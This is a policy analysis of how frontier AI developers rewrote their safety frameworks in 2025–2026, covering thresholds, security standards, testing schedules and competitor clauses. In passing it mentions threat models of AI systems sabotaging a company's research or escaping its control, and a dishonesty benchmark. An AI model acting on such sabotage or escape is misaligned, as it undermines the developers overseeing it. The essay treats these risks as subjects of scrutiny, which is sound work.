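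Anthropic's models were getting close to the lower tripwire. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But it added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

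These statements fit both explanations. The old test may have stopped working, or the company may have seen that a model would soon pass it. Anthropic gave the first explanation when it announced version 3.0, writing that pre-set levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. It gave the example of biology, where its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. It could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results, partly because stronger models came out before such studies finished. The announcement contained no similar account of automated research.

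Ambiguity is a good reason to replace a capability threshold. A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed one could write a clearer threshold at about the same capability level, or treat the threshold as crossed, as Anthropic says it did in other unclear cases. Instead, Anthropic dropped the lower threshold and kept the higher one. The higher one hasn't proved any clearer, since Anthropic rewrote it twice within five months and admits in the July changelog that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

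Williams and Freund report a better argument for the change. Under the old policy, crossing a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. A company that loses less by admitting a crossing may admit it sooner. This argument is about the company's honesty rather than the size of the danger, and outsiders could test it only by waiting to see whether Anthropic declared a crossing.

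The April revision began as a clarification. Readers had noticed that "compress two years into one" could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic said it meant the first. On its website, the company called the revision a minor update that did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes". One of these replaced the baseline in version 3.0, a fixed period that outsiders can at least try to measure, with the progress that would have happened without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

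In July Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach. The April wording could have covered a case in which AI tools were doing much of the research but progress was steady because computing power had become harder to buy. Anthropic decided that this case should not count, because such a trend might continue without accelerating, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The company also changed one condition from a trend that "could" lead to greater acceleration to one that "seems likely to". It attributed the revision to issues that had come up "in discussion", so the change rested on an argument and not on a new measurement. Mowshowitz, reviewing a later Anthropic report, noted that the threshold definitions had grown from simple statements into more specific ones, but outsiders have found them no easier to check.

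### From very low risk to a threshold met

Anthropic's reports on its models show how close it thought they were to its capability thresholds. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR (2026), which saw non-public material, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR published the review and an updated version in May, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report as the update anticipated.

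The second Risk Report came out on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude now produced a "large majority" of the code it merged and that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, although its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too near the top for the tests to show differences between them.

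METR checked this report too, with access to a private version and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Anthropic's July wording of the threshold had taken effect one week before 15 July.

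*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an Anthropic share prospectus in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

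The declaration counts against the simplest suspicion, that Anthropic kept changing the threshold to avoid ever admitting it had crossed it. Anthropic could make the declaration only because it had edited the threshold in April so that it is met if the company observes "or expects" a doubling. A company trying to avoid meeting the threshold would have had no reason to add those words. The declaration also gives some support to the argument that lower stakes make a company more candid, although a company selling shares has legal reasons to be candid too.

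By November, however, meeting the threshold required less of Anthropic than meeting the old first level once did. The company's own plans at this level consist of ambitious security research projects, which it had already launched by April, close monitoring of its internal AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and Risk Reports that outsiders review. The firmest rule on outside review applies only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on models it does not yet have, so it isn't clear that any current model triggers the rule.

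### Scoring the same models under both definitions

A developer can check whether a new definition makes any difference by scoring the same models under the old and new definitions, using the same evidence, and seeing where the results differ. That question is easier to settle than whether the new definition is better.

Suppose the developer that raised its biology threshold from doubling novices' success to tripling it has tested four models, which multiplied success by 1.3, 1.8, 2.4 and 2.7. The last two needed safeguards under the old threshold but not under the new one, so the dispute is about two models, both already tested. If no novice using either model got through the hardest laboratory step, the old threshold flagged two models that weren't dangerous. But if some novices got through it with the stronger model, the new threshold fails to flag a dangerous one.

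If no model crosses the threshold when re-scored under the new definition, the redefinition has had no effect so far. If the new threshold falls just above the capabilities of the developer's newest model, observers should want a very good explanation. Re-scoring can't show why the developer made the change, but it shows which product benefited, if any.

For Anthropic's automated-research threshold, an outsider can fill in only part of the table.

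| Models | Old first level (does an entry-level researcher's job) | What Anthropic and METR said under version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic: not crossed, but increasingly hard to rule out | Anthropic: very low risk. METR: case not adequately supported |
| Models of 15 July 2026 | Anthropic's policy no longer required an assessment | Anthropic: research not yet twice as fast. METR: plausibly over the early warning threshold |
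| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Anthropic's policy no longer required an assessment | Anthropic: not crossed, but uncertain |

The two later models in the first column matter most. Writing most of a company's code is only part of a junior researcher's job, so the July models may have fallen short of the old first level. But Anthropic had struggled to rule out that level for Claude Opus 4.6, and its tools were speeding up its research significantly by August. If a July model reached the old level, the February rewrite meant Anthropic did not have to write an affirmative case for that model.

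The July revision, by contrast, made no difference to those models if Anthropic's estimate is right. Research that isn't moving twice as fast as it would without AI doesn't meet the April definition, so it can't meet the July one, which only adds conditions. For the same reason, a company that met the July definition in November must have met the April one by then, and perhaps earlier.

Comparing versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 requires calculating effective scaleup, Anthropic's measure of progress. It combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. In Anthropic's illustration, each contributes a threefold gain in a year, for a ninefold scaleup. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of progress into one, which gives a scaleup of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold.

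Suppose ninefold was both the pace of 2018–2024 and the fastest sustained pace on record. Version 3.0 then requires an 81-fold scaleup, if we read it as Anthropic later explained it. Version 3.1 requires the square of the scaleup that would have happened without AI's help. Version 3.4 requires the larger of these two figures. The cases below are invented.

| Case | Scaleup without AI's help | Actual scaleup | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
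|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows slowly | 4-fold | 20-fold | Not met (needs 81) | Met (needs 16) | Not met (needs 81) |
| It grows as before | 9-fold | 85-fold | Met (needs 81) | Met (needs 81) | Met (needs 81) |
| It grows very fast | 16-fold | 100-fold | Met (needs 81) | Not met (needs 256) | Not met (needs 256) |

The April rewrite made the threshold easier to meet in a slowdown and harder to meet in a boom. The July rewrite kept the boom rule and removed the slowdown rule, so judged only on the pace of progress, version 3.4 is at least as hard to meet as either earlier version. Anthropic has a fair argument for the boom rule, because most of the progress in a boom comes from buying more computers, not from AI doing research.

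The slowdown case is harder to defend. AI's help there turns a fourfold scaleup into a 20-fold one, so AI is doing much of the research even though overall progress looks ordinary. A model doing that much research would have many chances to sabotage it or to influence how the company trains its successors. The old first level would probably have applied to such a model, because that level depended on what the model could do rather than how fast the field was moving. Anthropic has a separate category for misaligned models in sensitive roles, but at that level its own plan consists of describing the risk in its reports.

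To carry out this comparison with real numbers, an outsider would need:

- a score for each model since Claude Opus 4.6 against the old first level, with the evidence behind it;
- the yearly scaleup from 2018 to 2024, and for each year since;
- Anthropic's estimate of what the scaleup would have been without AI's help, and how it made the estimate;
- the forecast that led the company to declare the threshold met in November.

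Version 3.4 supplies none of these, and its ninefold pace is only an illustration. Anthropic does keep such evidence. METR (2025) reported receiving the internal evidence that Anthropic had used to rule Claude Opus 4 below an earlier autonomy threshold. METR's access is valuable, but the public must still rely on METR's judgment. Anthropic also kept the right to redact non-public information from METR's latest review, though METR could disclose any redactions. Anthropic may have good reasons to hide how much computing power it uses, but it could publish yearly ratios without revealing the totals.

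### A weapons threshold that moved both ways

In May 2026 Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert backing, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new one covers models that can replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, on a well-funded team trying to make a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 or worse.

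The new definition requires less extreme harm but a more capable model. A model that makes an expert team much faster but can't replace its top specialist could have met the old definition's ability requirement, but it doesn't meet the new one. Anthropic's changelog gives only one reason for the change, "to better track the threat model of concern". This may well be true, since scarce expertise is a plausible bottleneck, but readers can't tell what Anthropic learned or whether the change reclassified any existing model.

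### Which thieves must the safeguards stop?

A company can also redefine a safeguard by shortening the list of attackers it must stop. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which protects the weights of models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who secretly work for a very capable government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

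The company published a marked-up text and gave two reasons for the changes. The first concerned weapons. The company was worried about large numbers of people using a model with no protections, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards on any question) was more likely to cause this than theft. It thought employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. The second reason concerned automated research, where the danger was AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

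The second reason is sound but limited. The first has a gap, because one employee who copied the weights could post them online, and everyone who downloaded them would have an unprotected model. That is the outcome Anthropic said it was worried about. Having few capable employees makes a theft less likely, but it doesn't limit how many people could use the model afterwards.

Anthropic's explanation contained no new facts about insiders, jailbreaks or its own defences, and the company didn't say what had changed its mind. It could argue that jailbreaking a model is far easier than recruiting an insider, so the extra protection would do little while jailbreaks still worked. It could also argue that defending against trusted staff is one of the hardest problems in security, and that a standard no company can meet would not protect anyone. These arguments are reasonable, but they would have been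 equally reasonable in October 2024, when the company last clarified which attackers the standard covered.

Re-scoring works for safeguards as well. If Anthropic's security in May 2025 already stopped the insiders it had just excluded from its standard, the edit only changed the text; if not, the edit let the company declare that it had met a standard it would otherwise have failed. Anthropic's changelog and its log of policy updates don't show which was the case. Disclosing this would have revealed little to a thief, since the company had already announced that the standard no longer covered these people.

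### How often a company must test

A threshold is useful only if the company tests its models often enough to notice when one crosses it. Anthropic's first policy required a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective computing power or every three months of improvements to a finished model. In October 2024 the company extended the three-month interval to six months. It disclosed that its latest tests had been three days late and said the short interval had pushed its teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones.

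Anthropic relaxed the rule shortly after breaking it, which is a reason for scepticism. But the breach was tiny, the company disclosed it voluntarily, and the reason it gave for the change was the quality of the tests. It didn't explain why it rejected the option of keeping quick tests every three months and adding thorough ones every six.

The same revision removed a safety margin. The first policy had called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to provide this buffer, and argued that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to say how large a buffer should be. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how further progress would affect the results. But a company that is less sure where danger begins needs a larger margin, so this uncertainty doesn't justify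 a vaguer one.

Anthropic's next revision, in March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below it. The company explained that dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The explanation is plausible, but the old promise had a definite deadline, and the new one lets Anthropic build models at one level before deciding how to recognise the next.

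Version 3.0 then dropped the computing-power trigger and replaced the assessments with Risk Reports every three to six months. Zhu found that the announcement included the new schedule but did not mention that the fourfold trigger had been removed. Some protection remains, since Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. But the company now decides what counts as significant, whereas the old trigger was numerical.

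### Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has a similar threshold for automated research, and in September 2025 it removed the "2x" figure. Zhu quotes the earlier version, which covered a model that "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Zhu also quotes the later version, which covers a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In its announcement, the company said it had sharpened its definitions.

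The loss of "can" may matter more than the loss of "2x", which has attracted the most attention. Under Zhu's own rules, an example introduced by "e.g.", as "2x" was, is only illustrative. The old threshold applied to a model that could speed up AI development, even if nobody had used it for that. The new one applies only after the speed-up has happened, when it may be too late to prepare. Seven months later, Anthropic did the opposite by letting an expected speed-up count.

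"Historical rates" is also vaguer than "2020-2024 rates", though not necessarily harder to reach, since AI progressed more slowly in some earlier periods. To re-score a model under the new wording, an outsider has to choose a period and decide what "substantially" means. The new definition leaves more of these choices open than the old one did, so "sharpened" is the wrong word for the change.

xAI's case involves a number that was easy to check but not very demanding. In its December 2025 framework, the company said it would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. It planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. In June 2026 it replaced this with a promise to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk, with a margin of security, again without explanation.

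A model could lie 49% of the time and still pass the old test, so the new criteria may be stricter in practice. Their wording resembles the EU's rules, which suggests that lawyers helped write them. But anyone with access to a Grok model could run the old benchmark and check the result, which is true of few thresholds, while the new criteria depend on judgments made inside xAI. The company could have kept the old number as a minimum and added the broader criteria.

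OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 so that models derived from one below the High threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The exemption appears in a footnote and covers fine-tuned models (given further training), distilled models (smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one) and quantised models (compressed to run more cheaply). Zhu classes it as a weakening and found no mention of it in OpenAI's changelog.

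OpenAI's position is easy to defend for compressed models and for smaller models trained to copy a larger one. Both usually lose some ability, so a safe parent is good evidence that the copy is safe too. But fine-tuning can add ability. A model that falls just short of High in biology might cross that threshold after further training on specialist data, as might a customer's version trained for laboratory work. The word "ordinarily" leaves OpenAI room to make exceptions, but OpenAI didn't say what would count as one.

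OpenAI could have settled much of this with data it probably has, by listing past models alongside their fine-tuned versions and showing how much the scores changed. If fine-tuning had never raised a score by much, the exemption would be a justified reassessment. If it sometimes had, the company could have exempted only models whose parents were well below the threshold.

Meta made an even less visible edit to its framework in March 2025, replacing the file without changing the version number. The framework had covered models that "match or" exceed the abilities of the best existing ones. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered a new model that was only as capable as a rival's best. Meta gave no reason for the edit, though it would make sense to someone who cares only about the risk a model adds to what others already offer.

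### A revision that mostly tightened

Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven, by Zhu's count. Its previous revision, seven months earlier, had mostly weakened its commitments. Competition from Google's rivals had not obviously eased in between, so competition doesn't push every revision toward looser rules. New legal duties, such as California's, may have contributed to the stronger commitments.

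The tightening doesn't justify the earlier changes, because evidence that one threshold was too lax doesn't show whether the company was right to loosen another. Anyone judging the six weakened commitments would still have to compare the old and new wording and work out which models they affect.

Meta's revision the same month strengthened 13 commitments, weakened 11 and added 57, but such counts reveal little about whether a policy became stricter overall. Meta used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk level. Now it will release one if it has strong evidence that its safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Meta stated this change plainly in its changelog. Whether it was a good change depends almost entirely on how reliable those safeguards are, and the 57 additions have little bearing on that.

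## Is a rival's conduct a good reason to relax a safeguard?

So far the companies have mostly defended their revisions by citing tests, definitions or the nature of a risk, but sometimes a company says openly that it relaxed a commitment because of its competitors. An observer can then directly assess the argument that one company's restraint achieves little when others show none.

A rival's carelessness can make a particular safeguard pointless, because a criminal refused by one chatbot can try another, but it doesn't make the company's own model less dangerous. Whether it justifies relaxing the safeguard depends mostly on the kind of danger and on how well the company knows what its rival is doing. Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its pause commitment tests the argument on both points.

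### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In its first policy, Anthropic set out what it would do when a model triggered one of its warning tests. If the safeguards for the next level were ready, the company would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would improve the tests. If the model was close to the next level, the company would keep training paused until it had defined that level and put its protections against theft in place. If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down access to the weights, and its chief executive and head of security would consider deleting them.

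Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. It expected its most important near-term commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

In a footnote, Anthropic explained that it might relax the safeguards on a model if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. But it would not count the effects of other companies' language models, because that could start a "race to the bottom". If rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it "acceptable for ours to". Anthropic allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. Even then, it would consult governments and make its case publicly as far as it could.

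In 2023, Anthropic considered a version of the argument it relied on in 2026 and rejected it except in an emergency.

### How the exception grew

The second version of the policy, from October 2024, still opened with a promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it added steps before a pause. If a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network. These measures had to give the same level of assurance but be quicker or simpler to set up. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if interim measures failed, and it thought these steps "should rarely be necessary". It would also stop training any model at least as capable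 as one whose weights it couldn't yet protect.

This change is easier to defend than it may look. An interim measure that really gives the same protection does not reduce safety, and a firm promise to delete weights is stricter than the earlier promise to consider it. But executives with a product to launch now judged whether a substitute was good enough, and they only had to share their plan with the board. This part of the policy mentions setting expectations with "internal stakeholders" to prepare for a pause, but it does not mention money.

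The exception for rivals also became much wider. The 2023 version had required something like a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic put the new clause, which Williams and Freund quote, in a footnote. It applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would invest significantly in urging the US government to act. A capable competitor with weaker safeguards was now enough, and that could easily arise in the normal course of business. The opening page of the next version, in March 2025, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

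Version 3.0 removed that promise on 24 February 2026. The table compares the two approaches, following Williams and Freund's account.

| | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or release, with exceptions | No promise to pause. Anthropic describes the risk in a Risk Report and explains why it went ahead |
| Stronger safeguards in future | Promised, unless rivals do without them | Expected only if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |
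| Protecting weights from state-level thieves | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Plans for improvement | Broad standards for later levels, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective protections if it could do so at similar cost. Anthropic described one of the Roadmap's goals as a method of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined.

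The change of starting point may matter more than any single item. A company that promises strong safeguards and reserves the right to lower them has to justify each reduction, but if it promises weaker ones that it may raise, it never has to explain leaving them unchanged. Williams and Freund add that it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining commitments.

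### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's main reason was that the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on all developers. It argued that if it paused development to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful of them would set the pace. Anthropic would then fall behind and lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

Anthropic had hoped to avoid this problem. When it announced version 3.0, it explained that it had expected to add safeguards when a model crossed a capability threshold, and to use the evidence to convince governments and competitors to do the same. But the results, including those of its biology tests, were too ambiguous to convince anyone, and American politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. If Anthropic paused alone in those conditions, others might see it as a false alarm, and rivals might use the pause to attract investors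 and staff.

Anthropic also argued that it had met its existing standard at a reasonable cost, but that the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It quoted a RAND report that described the highest of its five security levels, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic's own judgment was also under pressure, because finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop.

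Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily have met them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, because readers can argue with a commitment that is weakened openly, and they would probably have missed a loose definition.

Little of this was new in 2026, however. Anthropic had foreseen in 2023 that competitors might be careless, and in October 2024 it listed RAND's report among its security guidance, in the same policy that renewed its promise not to train dangerous models without safeguards. The quotation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns RAND's fifth security level, while the standard that Anthropic moved to its industry recommendations was the fourth.

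Anthropic's new information was mostly that its tests couldn't settle whether a model was dangerous and that officials were not going to step in when a threshold came near. The company did not claim that its models had turned out safer than it feared. Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Anthropic may have been right to make the change, but by its own account it did so partly because of the disadvantages of acting alone, and the change wasn't mainly a reassessment of the danger.

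### How much does a lone pause achieve?

The argument for relaxing a safeguard because of a rival's conduct is strongest when the risk is misuse. Suppose a company delays releasing a model for six months to finish its safeguards, and each month in which any such model is available without safeguards adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. If no rival has such a model, the delay lowers that chance by 0.6 points. If a rival releases one without safeguards after two months, criminals can use that one instead, so the delay lowers the chance by only 0.2 points. If the rival's model is already available, the delay doesn't lower it at all.

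This reasoning fails for dangers that come from the model itself. If a company's AI might sabotage its research or escape its control, a rival's dangerous model adds a second danger rather than replacing the first. Suppose three companies each run an independent 1% risk of such a disaster. The chance that at least one happens is about 3%, and if one company pauses, it falls to about 2% even if the other two continue. The reasoning partly holds for theft of model weights, because a government that wants the best weights gains little from stealing the second best.

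Anthropic ended the pause commitment for both kinds of danger. It could reply that a careless company might be the first to build AI that automates research, which would do more harm than a pause by Anthropic would prevent. That reply depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it, and on it using its lead to make AI safer.

Critics object that a company is only as careful as its conduct, so a developer that drops a safeguard to keep up with less careful rivals has become less careful itself. After enough such steps, it would hardly matter which company was ahead. A company could give up one burdensome measure and still be the most careful in the field, so the objection doesn't refute Anthropic's argument. But an observer can't accept the argument permanently, because each further safeguard the company drops weakens the reason for wanting it to lead.

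### Was the promise ever unconditional?

Anthropic stressed in 2023 that it was acting unilaterally, so many readers took its pause commitment as binding regardless of what competitors did. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it, and that some people have lost trust in its commitments as a result.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" its biggest change, according to Williams and Freund. "Implied" understates the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause".

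Defenders of the change can point out that an exception always existed. Karnofsky himself recommended escape clauses in his 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer, for cases where a developer without such commitments was close to building more capable models. Anthropic had also reserved the right to revise the whole policy. But if Anthropic meant "we will pause if others do," it could have written that on the first page. Instead, it put a pledge there and the condition in a footnote. An earlier footnote had ruled out most of what the new one allowed.

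Some critics say people chose jobs or backed policies because of the promise. Defenders have asked for concrete cases and say they have seen few. By the standard US courts apply to agencies that change a policy people have relied on, Anthropic did fairly well on its main decision. It published its reasons on the day of the change and admitted that parts of its original plan had failed. It explained less clearly why facts it had known for years had become decisive.

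### Will others copy the retreat?

Many other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that these companies will cite the change as a reason to lower their own commitments without adding anything like Risk Reports. Defenders answer that no leading company would have paused on its own, so admitting it loses little. Critics reply that a promise can matter even if a company might break it, because breaking it is embarrassing. Once no company promises to prove that a model is safe before going ahead, going ahead without proof becomes normal.

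Meta began to allow the release of high-risk models with effective safeguards two months after version 3.0, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was following Anthropic. OpenAI already allowed the release of High models with sufficient safeguards, so the new rule brought Meta into line with OpenAI. Meta's rule also differs from Anthropic's change because release still depends on whether Meta's own safeguards work, not on what rivals do.

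Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the commitment and invoke the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and add new measures. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

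Their reasoning is persuasive on the question of honesty. An early, open change probably does less damage to other commitments than one that a company makes in the week it wants to release a dangerous model. But instead of dropping the whole promise, Anthropic could have kept it for dangers that a rival's model couldn't cause instead, such as sabotage by Anthropic's own systems. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding additions, including a minimum level of staff or spending for the Roadmap's goals and a rule that the board must approve releasing any model above a certain capability level. They also note that Anthropic largely grades its own work under the new system.

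### Competitor clauses compared

Several companies let rivals' behaviour affect their safeguards, but they attach very different conditions.

| Provision | What allows weaker safeguards | What the company promises in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | To consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | To invest significantly in urging the US government to act |
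| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI rigorously confirms this | Not to raise overall risk meaningfully, to announce the change, and to stay more protective than the rival and share information showing that it has |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No trigger, because Anthropic no longer promises the stronger safeguards on its own | To have its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve any Risk Report that relies partly on marginal risk |

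Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what rivals' models and other tools already create. A company can always make this risk look small by pointing to a rival that is careless enough.

OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the ordinary competitor clauses. It applies only to something a rival has already done, while Anthropic's 2024 clause also covered what a rival was about to do. Rivals can affect which safeguards OpenAI requires, but not whether a model reaches its High threshold in biology, because that threshold compares the model with the tools of 2021 rather than with what competitors now sell.

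But the same framework also lets OpenAI take rivals into account less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI attaches none of its three conditions to that step. If the group accepted a weaker safeguard because similar models were already on sale, the public might learn of it only if OpenAI mentioned it in its report on the model.

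Google DeepMind's 2025 revision of its framework added a provision for weighing competitors' risks. Meta instead took rivals into account by no longer covering new models that only match the best existing ones. If every company used Meta's rule, only the first to reach a dangerous ability would have to assess it, and the others could catch up without triggering their frameworks.

### Three firms and one weak safeguard

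In a hypothetical market, companies A, B and C sell equally capable models whose misuse filters block 90%, 70% and 40% of dangerous requests. Criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year. A and B then cite C to invoke a competitor clause and cut their filters to 41%, just above C's. Later C improves its filter to 80%.

The result depends on whether criminals all find and use the weakest model or stay with the company they already use. If they stay, A gets 500 of the attempts, B gets 300 and C gets 200.

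| Filters (A, B, C) | Successful attempts if criminals seek out the weakest model | Successful attempts if criminals stay where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 90%, 70%, 40% | 600 | 260 |
| A and B relax: 41%, 41%, 40% | 600 | 592 |
| C improves, A and B had never relaxed: 90%, 70%, 80% | 300 | 180 |
| C improves, A and B stay relaxed: 41%, 41%, 80% | 590 | 512 |

If criminals always seek out the weakest model, A and B's strong filters were achieving nothing, and relaxing them does no immediate harm. Defenders of competitor clauses have this case in mind. If criminals instead stay with the model they already use, relaxing the filters more than doubles the number of successful attempts. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would permit the change in the first case and forbid it in the second, so the company would need evidence about how criminals choose a model as well as about C's filter.

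A company could also get around that condition in small steps. When criminals stay put, each percentage point A takes off its filter adds five successful attempts, about 2% of the original total, which may not look like a meaningful increase. Lowering the filter from 90% to 41% adds 245. A company should measure any change against its original safeguards, not last month's.

The last two rows show how a clause can do damage later. C's improvement would have halved the successful attempts among criminals who shop around, but with A and B still at 41%, it achieves almost nothing because the criminals move to A and B. Keeping a safeguard that looks useless now may make a rival's later reform worthwhile.

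The three companies can also weaken one another's filters without meaning to. Suppose each company matches its weakest rival but underestimates the others' filters by five percentage points. A and B think C's filter blocks 35% and cut theirs to 35%. C thinks they are at 30% and cuts its own to 30%. A and B respond by going to 25%, and on the eighth move C has no filter, though every company could show that it was only responding to the others.

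OpenAI's conditions would stop that spiral. Rigorous confirmation would show that C's true figure is 40%, and the promise to stay more protective would keep A and B at 41% or above. C would then have no weaker rival to cite. But the conditions don't stop C from cutting its filter to 10% for its own reasons. If criminals seek out the weakest model, A and B could then follow C down to 11%, so the least careful company would still determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

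A clause that depends on forecasts of a rival's conduct is more dangerous, because two companies can trigger it for each other. If company A expects company B to release a dangerous model without safeguards, and B expects the same of A, each could lower its protections under Anthropic's 2024 wording before the other had done anything. Both forecasts would then come true.

"More protective" can also be ambiguous. Suppose company A has excellent filters but monitors its users poorly, while company B has poor filters but excellent monitoring. If A weakens its filters to just above B's level, and B weakens its monitoring to just above A's, both end up poor at both. Each can still truthfully say it is ahead of its rival on the safeguard it relaxed. A company should have to compare its whole set of protections with its rival's.

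### What an observer can check

A claim about a rival's safeguards is factual, so observers can ask which company and model it refers to, what safeguard is missing, and how anyone knows. Misuse filters are the easiest to check, because anyone with access to the rival's product can try to get past them. Security for model weights is much harder to check from outside, and companies know little about one another's security or about models used only internally. A developer that says it relaxed its security because of a rival should therefore have to show confirmation from an outside auditor or a government institute.

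The rival's failing should also involve the same safeguard that the company relaxes. A competitor's weak filter may make another company's filter less useful, but it's no reason for that company to protect its weights less carefully or to stop testing its models for sabotage.

Public notice matters more here than for other changes, because a company that uses a competitor clause weakens its practice without editing its framework. A reader who compares versions won't see the change. When METR first proposed such policies in 2023, it suggested that a company invoking an exception should tell its staff, its board and the government that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe. OpenAI promises to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, but its framework doesn't say how soon or in how much detail. A useful notice would name the rival's model, describe the old and new safeguards, and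 give the evidence that overall risk hadn't risen.

An observer should also check whether the company tightens the safeguard again when the rival improves. Read strictly, OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would require this. In the example, A would have to go above 80% once C reached that level. But OpenAI sets no date for checking on the rival, and a company that has stopped spending money on a filter may be slow to look. Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better protections would also push it to tighten, although the condition about similar cost could let it avoid doing so. If a company cites a rival when it relaxes a rule and keeps the rule relaxed after the rival improves, the rival was probably not the real reason.

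### Does the company want everyone to slow down?

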